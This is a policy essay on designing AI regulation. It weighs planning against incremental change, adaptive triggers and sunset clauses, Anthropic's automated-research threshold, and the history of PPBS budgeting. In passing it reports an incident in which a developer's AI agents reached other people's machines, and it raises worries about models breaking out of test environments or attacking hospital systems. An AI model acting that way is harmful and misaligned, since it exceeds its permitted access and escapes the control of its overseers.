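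The difficulty is in scoring the versions. If the 12 choices did not affect one another, the analyst could pick the best option for each one separately, using only the effects of the 24 single changes. But the choices do interact, and even if they did so only in pairs, she would also need the effects of 264 paired changes, or 288 effects in all. A computer could easily add these up, but a hundred results could not pin down 288 separate effects, even if a hundred governments had similar AI laws, which they do not. This is a small example of the lack of causal knowledge that Wildavsky described.

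The arithmetic also doesn't settle which values matter more. Say version A scores 8 for safety and 3 for open access to AI, and version B scores 5 and 7. If both goals count equally, B wins by 12 points to 11. If safety counts double, A wins by 19 to 17. A computer can calculate both results instantly, but Congress would still have to choose between them.

Real choices also aren't limited to three options each. Edward Banfield, an American political scientist, pointed out in *Ends and Means in Planning* that the number of possible actions is very large, perhaps infinite, and that no decision-maker could evaluate more than a small fraction of them. Somebody therefore has to pick the 12 choices and the 36 options before the computer starts, and may miss the best idea.

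The branch analyst can also go wrong, by missing changes that only work together. Suppose the present regime scores 50. Inspectors without the power to halt a model cost money and achieve little, so adding them gives 48. Adding the halting power without inspectors gives 49, because nobody knows when to use it. Adding both gives 60. An analyst who tries one change at a time rejects each of them and never finds the 60. This is the planners' case for joint design. Judging by the table, checking changes in pairs may be a modest way to meet it, since that takes a year, while checking everything takes 2,100 years.

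### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of these arguments in AI policy comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology rather than an approaching superintelligence. It argues that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. It also argues that people will remain in control throughout, and that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

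"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a compromise between treating AI as a normal technology and treating it as a potential superintelligence would probably not work, because each view calls for steps that the other considers dangerous. Letting only a few licensed companies build powerful models might help to contain a superintelligence. But if AI is a normal technology, that restriction concentrates the market, and a flaw in one model then affects everybody who relies on it. Encouraging open-weight models has the opposite effects.

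Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the usual solution of multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and choosing the policy with the highest total. They argued that there is no record of similar events and no exact model from which to calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. People also disagree about the values, such as how much worse human extinction is than a disaster that humanity survives.

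They proposed resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They wanted governments to prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. These include research on risks, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems, whistleblower protection and a duty to report incidents, all of which they hoped people on both sides could accept. Promoting open models and having several competing regulators would help only if AI is a normal technology, and they advised governments to pursue those steps cautiously and be ready to change course.

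They did not oppose regulation, and credited a 2000 US law that made electronic signatures valid with helping online commerce. They objected to laws that fix categories too early. Calling all AI in hiring "high-risk", for example, lumps together a program that rejects applicants and one that only turns scanned application forms into text.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a sequel by Kapoor and Narayanan, gives three signs that a measure is extraordinary and therefore needs a stronger justification: it acts on harm that people expect but have not yet seen, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or it bypasses the normal process of government. The MONITOR Act's approval step has the first sign but not the third, since Congress would have to pass it. Whether it has the second depends on the danger. The developer is not directly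 responsible if a criminal misuses a model, which is the kind of case the sequel mostly discusses, but plainly bears more responsibility if the model itself attacks a hospital's computers.

Kapoor and Narayanan's practical objection is that limiting who can have powerful models delays others by at most a few months, because other developers catch up. The evidence supports this fairly well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A few months could still be valuable if software companies use them to fix flaws, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that early testing could give defenders more time.

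Narayanan and Kapoor's weakest claim is that careless systems will fail early, where little is at stake. The summer 2026 incident that Amodei described roughly fits that prediction, since it came early and did little damage. But the developer was one of the most experienced in the world, and its agents still reached other people's machines. Slow adoption doesn't protect against this either, because an AI company can use its newest model in its own laboratory immediately.

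*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objected that slow early effects do not make a technology normal, but accepted that the policy conclusions might be correct for other reasons. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, noted that the argument does not apply to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. Governments can pass such laws without forecasting superintelligence.

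Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that resilience needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals and power companies to act, and that they consider the US government bad at all this. A government too disorganised to carry out a blueprint may also be too disorganised to do many small things well. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and audits, which both camps support. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but the commitment is voluntary.

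### Whether AI can do the planning

If planners lack knowledge and analysis, perhaps AI can now supply them. The most careful argument for this is about companies. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. They asked who should own the cafés to give everyone the best incentive to invest effort.

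Two quantities decide the answer. The first, λ (lambda), measures how much more an extra unit of a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the cafés. A λ of 1.3 means 30% more. The other, α (alpha), is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to do better when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to add more than 60%. This assumes that headquarters can learn what the managers know. If managers can't pass on their knowledge of local tastes, the model leads to Hayek's conclusion, and the managers should own the cafés.

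Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argued that AI changes this in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that can travel, as when Walmart's central systems learn from sales records what a shopkeeper once knew about customers. It also lets headquarters handle more at once. With N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their businesses, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

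If there are ten cafés, α is still 0.2, and headquarters can process five of the cafés, coordination must multiply the value of effort by about 2.5 before central ownership is sure to do better. If AI lets headquarters process all ten, the required multiple falls to about 1.24.

This is a serious answer to part of Hayek's argument and to Lindblom's point about brainpower. A regulator with good AI tools could read every incident report in the country, which no staff of the 1960s could have done. But a regulator differs from the headquarters of a café chain in two important ways. Everyone in the model agrees on what counts as output and wants more of it, while people disagree about what an AI law is for. The headquarters also owns its cafés and can demand their sales records, whereas a regulator depends on companies that may gain by hiding bad test results. Better software does not help the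 regulator analyse results it never receives.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig listed limits to their own argument. Machines do worse on rare cases with little data, and the first AI catastrophe would be such a case. They thought local decisions could have the advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, and the AI industry is in such a period. They also noted that machines may create new situations as fast as other machines learn to deal with the old ones. Companies subject to an AI law would have tools at least as good as the regulator's, and probably better.

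In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that algorithms often beat people where many past cases link causes to results, as in bail decisions, but struggle to predict revolutions, hit songs and sudden technical breakthroughs because the necessary data do not exist. He compares these limits with those Hayek saw in planners. The economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela go further in *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (2023), arguing that market knowledge comes into being only as people buy, sell and compete, so no computer, however powerful, could collect it beforehand.

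Something similar may be true of AI rules. Companies will work out how to get round a reporting duty only after it exists and their lawyers start work on it. A regulator should run simulations, which might suggest some of the tricks, but the results would be guesses about what people will invent.

Politics is also an obstacle to comprehensive planning. Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* argues that even a coordinator who understood a problem as a whole would have many reasons not to treat it that way or to spell out every implication. For example, a minister might not want to publish a computer analysis showing that the best AI policy would close a large employer in her district.

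### Lindblom's second thoughts

Lindblom's 1959 article became one of the most cited in its field, but scholars did little to develop it. In *Incrementalism*, Bendor blamed this partly on a misunderstanding of what Lindblom was doing. Lindblom caused some of the confusion himself by using the same name for the claim that policy should change by small steps and the claim that analysis has to be incomplete.

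In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Charles Lindblom separated incremental politics from strategic analysis. Incremental politics means changing policy a little at a time, whether or not anyone has analysed the change thoroughly. Strategic analysis means deliberately simplifying a problem, for example by studying a few familiar options, concentrating on known ills instead of ideal goals, or planning to try something and revise it. An official can do either without the other. A regulator might spend three years studying whether to move a compute threshold slightly, while a government might halt all large training runs after an accident with hardly any analysis.

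Lindblom still thought that complete analysis was impossible, and that analysts who aim at it leave things out by accident instead of by choice. But someone who accepts all of Hayek's and Wildavsky's arguments can still think a large step on AI is worth taking, if the reasons for it do not depend on having predicted everything. Lindblom also argued that a quick series of small changes can alter a policy more than a large reform that comes once in a generation.

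He had also lost some of his confidence in mutual adjustment. His *Politics and Markets* (1977) had argued that business holds a privileged position in democracies, because governments depend on companies for jobs and investment and so listen to them before they ask. If he was right, leaving AI policy to bargaining among interests would favour the AI companies, who could end up with much the same influence that David Sacks accused Amodei of seeking through a blueprint.

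## The case for rules that are built to be revised

Lindblom's later distinction between small steps and incomplete analysis allows for the third position, in which a legislature takes a large step on AI and also decides how officials will correct it afterwards. Its supporters agree with the planners that a legislature has to adopt some rules together, and with the incrementalists that nobody will get the details right the first time. The difficulty is deciding what to settle now and what to leave open.

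### Mixed scanning

In "Mixed-Scanning" (*Public Administration Review*, 1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed combining comprehensive planning with incrementalism. He compared making policy to watching the weather by satellite. A comprehensive planner would photograph the entire sky in detail as often as possible and collect more pictures than anyone could analyze. An incrementalist would study the places where storms had recently formed and miss storms forming elsewhere. Etzioni wanted one camera to cover the whole sky in little detail and another to zoom in on whatever looked suspicious in the wide picture. He admitted that the wide camera would overlook some trouble that only a close view could reveal. He thought the division of effort between the two should depend on how much harm a missed hurricane would do.

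In government, the wide look serves what Etzioni called fundamental decisions, which set a direction. Incremental decisions then fill in the details. American defence spending roughly doubled as a share of national output when the Korean War began, then moved only slightly from year to year for the rest of the 1950s. One large decision had set the level from which those small changes started, and someone who studied only the later budgets would miss it.

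For AI, officials taking a wide look might quickly review every harm people fear, from biased hiring software to a model that hijacks computers, asking only which could become too large to repair. They would then study those few closely. Congress would decide whether anyone may halt a model, and a regulator would decide how many days' notice the company gets. But the method depends on somebody recognising a fundamental decision, which may look minor. For example, a company that first lets a model write its own training code may see this as a convenience for its engineers.

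### Adaptive pathways

Etzioni gave little guidance on when to look again. Dutch water researchers have worked on that question because engineers have to build dikes without being able to predict the sea level. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published "Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways" in the journal *Global Environmental Change*. In their method, the analyst works out how bad conditions could get before each measure became inadequate, which is its tipping point, rather than designing for a single forecast. A dike might stop being good enough after 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, whether that happens in 2050 or 2110. The analyst then maps which measures could take over at each tipping point, and prefers early measures that keep several routes open. Officials watch signposts, such as the measured sea level, and start the next measure when a signpost reaches its trigger value.

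Britain's Environment Agency used a similar approach in its 2012 plan for London's flood defences. After a review in 2023, it moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

For example, suppose an AI law relies on outside testing that takes eight weeks per model. The tipping point comes when the gap between new models falls to eight weeks, because the testers then have no slack. The next measure, placing inspectors inside the companies, has to be ready by then and takes a year to set up. If each gap is two weeks shorter than the one before, the regulator has to start as soon as an 18-week gap ends, because the next four gaps (16, 14, 12 and 10 weeks) add up to 52 weeks. If each gap is four weeks shorter, the regulator has to start after a 28-week gap.

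Pathways therefore reduce the need for forecasts but don't remove it. Planners can define a tipping point without predicting when it will arrive, but they must set the trigger early enough to put the next measure in place, and how early depends on how fast conditions are changing.

### Five ways to change a rule

Lawmakers have several devices for building change into a rule. The devices differ in who acts, on what evidence, and how quickly.

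An if-then commitment specifies in advance which safeguard will apply if a particular capability or risk is found. The company makes that finding under a voluntary policy, and a regulator makes it under a law. The safeguard can then take effect within days, if it is ready, without anyone changing the text of the commitment. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes such triggers for ministries, courts and other public bodies. Certain incidents or capabilities would automatically lead to stricter access controls, an independent review or a suspension. Xavier has not tested the scheme.

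A scheduled review requires an agency to re-examine a rule by a set date, using whatever evidence it has gathered. Xavier wanted reviews every three or six months. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices need changes. A reviewer can usually only propose a change, so the old rule stays if nobody acts on the proposal.

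A sunset clause reverses that default. The rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, and the legislature needs no evidence to renew it or let it expire. A sunset clause can therefore remove a good rule as quickly as a bad one. In July 2023 Congress failed to renew a program that required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks from terrorists, and federal inspections stopped even though the plants were no safer than they had been the month before.

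With delegated updates, the legislature fixes the purpose of a law and lets another body change the technical parts. Under the AI Act, the Commission can add a use of AI to the high-risk list if it falls in an area the list already covers and is at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, extendable by another three. The Commission can adjust the Act's compute threshold in the same way. Kolt and colleagues noticed that the Commission doesn't have to act on any particular piece of evidence. They thought this might be an advantage, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. It also lets the Commission do nothing for years without breaking any rule.

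In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator picks firms to try out a product under supervision, for a limited time and with some protection from penalties. The regulator sets the terms, and the trial produces evidence within months. But only the participants get the special terms, and somebody else has to change the rule for everyone. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, pointed to Spain's national AI sandbox as the case to watch but judged it too early to say whether it worked. Sandboxes probably suit hospital software better than frontier models, because the trial itself is dangerous if the worry is that a model will break out of its test environment.

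### Anthropic's research threshold

One of the best-documented AI triggers is in a company's own rules. Several AI developers have published safety frameworks that name the capabilities they consider dangerous and state what they will do if they find them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that one company's pause might let less careful developers set the pace.

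Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic, was franker in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that the company might well reach the next thresholds within two years and could not build the required security by then without something like a pause. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold would, by his account, have hurt the company badly and brought the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it, although he did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls.

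Karnofsky also described a "grey zone" in the evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite running a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger may therefore take effect long before one that requires proof of the danger.

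Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

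Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. If computing power triples in a normal year and better algorithms triple what developers get out of it, the total grows 9-fold, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it decided that steady progress would not count even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

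By August the company was close to the threshold, reporting that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the same report and calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that means growth of about 76-fold in a year, against 81-fold at the threshold. Nobody can measure AI progress that finely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, thought they probably had not. METR separately estimated that progress in October was about twice as fast as the earlier pace, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gave the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. In the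 policy's example, that range means growth of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year.

The decision came during Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's filing:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
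- On 9 November, it published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, stating that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

The last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort. Others thought the company was late. On 6 November, Cotra (2026) had argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on METR's public findings, that Anthropic had already crossed the line.

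Anthropic had a good reason to count expected progress. Its benchmark results measure models it has already finished, so a company that waits for them will act after the acceleration has begun. A regulator that has to start hiring after an 18-week gap has the same problem. The drawback of counting expected progress is that outsiders cannot check the decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Zinner pointed out that the filing left out which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, and when.

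Meeting the threshold did not stop any work. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by carrying out ambitious security research, keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, testing its models' behaviour systematically, getting better at finding ways round its own safeguards, and publishing risk reports that an outside expert reviews. It had launched the security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it reached the safeguards goal on 6 October. Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security that would stop even its own chief executive from misusing a model, but has not committed to them.

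Twenty days later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause was more drastic than any of the planned steps on that list.

Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to be honest about its risks once honesty no longer forced it to stop. Anthropic's declaration fits that prediction, but one case is weak evidence, and the company may instead have been honest because American securities law exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads investors in such a filing. If Karnofsky is right, designers of triggers must choose between severe consequences, which give the company a motive to deny that it has reached the threshold, and mild ones, which may change little when the company admits it.

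### Who decides that a trigger has been met

Taking the decision away from the company would ease the first half of that choice. Carvão and colleagues proposed a "Dynamic Governance Model" in which government and industry would write evaluation standards together, independent auditors would check companies against them, and legislatures, agencies and courts would settle who is liable. Government and industry would then revise the standards based on what the auditors and courts learned. The proposal is based partly on UL, an American company that has certified the safety of electrical goods for over a century.

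They accepted that powerful companies might capture the body that writes the standards, and suggested seats for consumer groups and small firms, public records of meetings, waiting periods before regulators can take jobs in industry, and sunset clauses. They also noted that critics accuse UL itself of conflicts of interest. Their plan depends on Congress to create the framework, but of the 150 AI bills they counted in the Congress of 2023 and 2024, committees reported out 17 and none became law.

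Outside reviewers can expose a weak self-assessment without having the power to correct it. In May, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, questions and framing. METR could publish these objections, but Anthropic kept the final say. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

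A regulator with its own testers would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Kolt and colleagues, who favour early action, suggested tightening a safety standard based on interim test results instead of waiting for final ones. They argued that the harm from delay can multiply while the expense of caution only adds up. Suppose an AI failure does $1 million of damage in its first week and the damage doubles weekly, while a precaution costs $10 million a week. Ten weeks of precaution would cost $100 million, but in the eleventh week alone the failure would do about $1 billion of damage. The argument is strong where damage spreads from one system to the next, but it does not apply to a biased hiring program, which harms about as many people in the tenth week as in the first.

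Signposts can also become less reliable over time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities that matter most for automated research are getting harder to measure. Companies also adapt to the rules. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, described how firms get round a regulator's categories by splitting a high-risk system into parts that each count as low-risk. Revising the rule afterwards helps only if the regulator can do it faster than companies find new ways around it.

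### How often governments revise on purpose

Governments have had decades to try this approach outside AI. In a 2010 paper in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen searched American environmental, health and safety regulation for "planned adaptation", meaning programs that both revised their rules as knowledge changed and took steps to produce that knowledge. They found only a handful. This first survey, limited to one country, mainly shows that governments seldom set up such programs. It does not show that the programs fail once they exist.

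Their best example was air pollution regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set its first limits on fine particles in 1997, while scientists and industry were still arguing over the health evidence. Congress then paid for a research program, overseen by a National Research Council committee. The EPA used the new studies in its next review and tightened the daily limit in 2006.

The same program also shows how reviews lapse. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air standards every five years. The agency revised its particle standard in 1987 and not again until 1997, after the American Lung Association sued and a court set a deadline. The five-year requirement eventually worked because outsiders could sue to enforce it. Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months, but its policy is voluntary and gives outsiders no similar right if a report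 is late.

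## Why program budgeting failed in most agencies and lasted in Defense

In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which had replaced the Bureau of the Budget a year earlier, told agencies that they no longer had to submit program memoranda, special studies or multi-year financial plans. Allen Schick, a political scientist who specialised in budgeting, described the end of PPBS in the civilian agencies in "A Death in the Bureaucracy" (*Public Administration Review*, 1973). Officials already had a fair idea of how little most agencies had done with the system, because government staff had tried to count the results in 1969.

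### The counts from 1969

That year the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published a collection of papers on PPBS. In one of them Jack Carlson, an assistant director at the Bureau of the Budget, reported on the "Major Program Issues" that the Bureau raised with agencies each year. It had put about 380 issues to 17 agencies, which analysed about half of them. Carlson counted 16% of the analyses as useful in human resource programs, such as education and welfare, but nearly 90% in community and economic development. He rated about a quarter of the program memoranda adequate or better.

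The Bureau was grading work it had ordered for a system it ran. Carlson had good reason to show progress, so his low marks are more believable than his high ones. "Useful" also meant useful to the Bureau, so a study that helped Bureau staff turn down a department's request might have earned a high mark from them and a low one from the department.

Keith Marvin of GAO and Andrew Rouse of the Bureau studied how agencies worked rather than judging the documents they produced. From more than 400 interviews in 16 agencies, they found three agencies that were making real progress. They also listed 13 factors that seemed to go with progress, including the number and skill of an agency's analysts and whether its head wanted and used their work.

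Thirteen factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 8,192 ways, so interviews covering 16 agencies could not show which factors mattered most or whether some mattered at all. An official whose agency had done badly was also more likely to blame the Bureau's timetable than his own staff. Marvin and Rouse's list is a set of well-informed suspicions, most of which later writers have turned into rival explanations.

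### Whether anyone could have done it

Wildavsky wrote in "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS" (*Public Administration Review*, 1969) that "no one can do PPBS." He argued that people could describe program budgeting in general, but nobody knew what it should look like in a particular department.

William Gorham, who had run the analysis staff at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, told Congress that his staff had not tried to work out whether an extra million dollars would do more good in health, education or welfare, and that he no longer believed anyone could. He said no analysis would show whether the country gained more from sending a poor child to preschool or from giving an old man medical care.

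Gorham's department nevertheless produced one of the best-known studies of the PPBS years, which estimated how much various health programs would cost for each death they prevented. Persuading people to wear seat belts came out at $87, screening for cervical cancer at $3,470, and a program against colon and rectal cancer at $42,944. An official could use these figures to choose among the programs because all of them were meant to prevent deaths. The figures were no help with arthritis, which causes a lot of pain but few deaths, or with schools.

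Even the seat-belt figure depended on a guess about how many people a publicity campaign would persuade. As late as 1983, only about one American driver in seven wore a belt. The government never tested the campaign at full scale, so the analysts may have been right, but the low rate suggests that the cheapest item on the list was also one of the least certain.

In May 1969, Elmer Staats, who headed GAO as Comptroller General, similarly told Congress that the lack of agreement on how to measure social benefits was a major reason agencies had not made more use of PPBS (Staats, 1969). Two years earlier, Congress had told GAO to find out whether the government's anti-poverty programs were meeting their objectives, and the work had gone much better for some programs than for others.

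| Program | What GAO found when it tried to measure the benefits |
|---|---|
| Head Start, for poor children under school age | Test scores and teachers' ratings could show short-term gains, but too many other influences would affect the children later |
| Adult Basic Education | Drop-out rates misled the evaluators, because some students left once they could read well enough to get a driving licence |
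| Upward Bound, which prepared poor teenagers for college | Good records existed, and a contractor estimated that direct economic benefits would quite likely exceed costs |
| Job training | Evaluators could compare people's later work and earnings, though tracing them was expensive |

All four programs dealt with human resources, the area where Carlson found the fewest useful analyses, so the area as a whole was not beyond analysis. Evaluators did best when a program's participants would soon achieve a result that could be measured in money, such as a wage. They did worst with Head Start, which stayed popular with parents and teachers although studies had found very little economic benefit. Staats took this popularity as a sign that the program had some value nobody had yet learned to measure. The parents may instead have been mistaken, and the analysts had no way to tell which explanation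 was right.

Wildavsky was therefore right about the most ambitious version of PPBS, in which analysts compare every program with every other. He went too far if he meant that a department cannot usefully analyse its own choices, because several departments did.

PPBS probably did not fail because of its breadth alone. American Affairs' *Accounting for State Capacity*, a 2025 essay that is very critical of PPBS, describes a system from the 1930s that covered about 220,000 public works projects. Every ten days the Treasury used punch cards from each state to produce a report of almost 2,500 pages for the White House and one of about 200 pages for leaders in Congress. But the Treasury recorded only contracts and payments, while analysts under PPBS had to answer questions roughly like whether a bridge in Ohio was worth more than a school in Texas.

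The Treasury's system also disappeared, although it worked. It ran on emergency money and ended when that money stopped after the Second World War. Whether a system lasts is a poor guide to whether it worked, so program budgeting's survival at the Pentagon is weak evidence that it succeeded there.

### Too fast, and beside the real budget

Marvin and Rouse's findings support a less philosophical explanation, that the government introduced PPBS badly. The Bureau gave agencies less than four months to design a complete program structure, and 22 of them needed trained analysts at the same time. According to American Affairs, no agency received any warning before the August 1965 announcement.

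The same essay claims that when agencies asked the Bureau for help, it replied that the order was unworkable and that it could not guide them. That account must be incomplete, since the Bureau issued several sets of detailed instructions. The essay also misdates Johnson's announcement to 1964. The claim may still be partly true, because many of the Bureau's own budget staff disliked the new system.

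Harry Havens, who worked at the Bureau and its successor for ten years before he joined GAO, saw why program budgeting failed in most agencies. In *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977), he recalled that the people who ran the ordinary budget felt threatened by PPBS, and that its promoters often left them out, hinting that they should stick to "counting beans". The analysts therefore lost the help of the people who knew how money actually moved through the government. Schick made the same criticism more sharply, saying that the analysts never got into the routines by which an agency prepares and defends its budget.

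This could happen without anyone rejecting the analysis. Suppose a department's analysts show in July that one training program places twice as many people in jobs as another that costs the same. In September the budget staff draw up the request under the headings that Congress uses and add 4% to both programs, as they did the year before. The study goes to the Bureau in a separate binder. Everyone has met the deadline, but the study has not affected where the money goes.

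But the rollout cannot explain everything. Every agency got the same instructions and roughly the same dates, yet the share of useful work ranged from 16% to nearly 90%. Agencies started with different amounts of experience in this kind of analysis. Economists had been estimating the costs and benefits of dams and other public works for years, while evaluating a preschool program was new to almost everyone.

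Haste was not a problem at the Agency for International Development (AID), which ran American foreign aid. AID's forerunner had planned aid around objectives for each country since 1958, and since 1962 AID's missions abroad had compared alternative programs over several years and estimated their costs. William Gaud, AID's administrator, therefore told Senator Henry Jackson's Subcommittee on National Security and International Operations in July 1968 that Johnson's order had come "not as a shock, but as a fillip" (*Planning-Programming-Budgeting*, 1968).

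Gaud found the system quite useful for long-term development, which made up nearly three-quarters of the money he requested. Most of the rest was short-term support for governments such as those of South Vietnam and Laos. He thought formal analysis was of limited use for these "essentially political programs", because the objectives changed with events, nobody could predict the costs, and officials had few options to choose from. AID had the experience and the staff, and its managers believed in the method, but it still did little for this kind of aid.

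Gaud also told the senators that in the latest round Washington had cut about a quarter of what the missions asked for, or $800 million, leaving a budget of $2.5 billion. These cuts cannot be credited to PPBS, because AID had held such reviews since at least 1961 and Gaud said that cuts of this size were not unusual.

### Politics, and who could overrule whom

Harlow (1973), in *On the Decline and Possible Fall of Ppbs*, blamed program budgeting's failure on the reformers' naive idea of politics. He thought the system as a whole failed for exactly the reasons its early critics had given, and that its useful parts had never needed the overall framework. Schick had argued in "Systems Politics and Systems Budgeting" (*Public Administration Review*, 1969) that much of American politics accepts whatever outcome fair bargaining produces, while a program budget requires people to judge that outcome.

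Lindblom had noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose, and a program memorandum could upset such an agreement by stating one. If the Department of Agriculture says a farm subsidy is meant to help poor farmers, the members of Congress who vote for it on behalf of large growers will have to explain why their districts should benefit.

Senator Jackson gave his panel three reasons for caution about PPBS in foreign affairs. Officials can seldom plan foreign policy far ahead except in the broadest terms. They may distort an issue by looking for numbers to replace judgement. And the Secretary of State controlled his own department but had only "varying and limited control" over the other agencies working abroad, so it was unclear who would use a foreign affairs program budget to make decisions.

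The last of these points explains more than Jackson used it to explain. A program that cuts across organizations is useful only to somebody who can move money between them. At the Pentagon, the Secretary of Defense could move money from an Air Force bomber to a Navy submarine. In civilian government, nobody below the President could move money from the Department of Labor to the Office of Education. Presidents have little time for such decisions, and Congress can reverse them.

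Politics alone does not explain why program budgeting failed in most agencies, because it lasted at the Pentagon even though military bases and weapons contracts matter to members of Congress everywhere. *US Defense Budget Reform* (Wilson, 2023) shows how gently Congress treated the department while PPBS was new. As late as 1968 to 1970, the annual bill authorising defence programs ran to about ten pages, and members usually passed it after less than a day of debate. A former junior official under McNamara remembered that to find out whether Congress would agree, you could "go over and talk to four people".

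Congress began to interfere more in the defence budget in the 1970s. By the end of the decade the defence bills were hundreds of pages long, and every year committees changed more than half of the lines in the President's defence budget. That made military spending less stable and slower to plan. The Pentagon kept PPBS anyway, so interference from Congress cannot be the main reason other agencies dropped it. A more likely reason is that no one had authority over several departments.

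### The claim that it half succeeded

Havens thought claims that PPBS had died were exaggerated. He distinguished the paperwork, which he agreed was badly planned, from the underlying idea that officials should compare the costs and benefits of different options and look several years ahead. By Havens's account, budget staff had learned that such analysis was useful and kept doing it after 1971 as part of the ordinary budget, where he thought it worked best. He wrote that PPBS became effective partly because people stopped treating it as something special.

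Havens also saw something suspiciously like PPBS in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974, which required projections of the effects of budget decisions five years ahead and called for special studies of the choices facing Congress.

The resemblance is real, but it does not show that the act came from PPBS. Wilson traces the act to a fight between Congress and President Nixon over defence and domestic spending. Members wanted their own figures because they no longer trusted the President's, and they would probably have wanted them even if PPBS had never existed. Havens also defined PPBS so broadly that its survival would be hard to disprove. If every multi-year forecast counts as a descendant, so do forecasts that owe nothing to PPBS.

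The evidence is better for his narrower claim about staff. The Bureau required thousands of pages of analysis, so agencies had to hire people who could write them, and many of those analysts stayed on. On a generous reading, Carlson's figures reflect a new profession that was still learning. If a quarter of the memoranda were adequate, that was a bad result for a system meant to run the whole government, but less bad if the system is judged as training for analysts.

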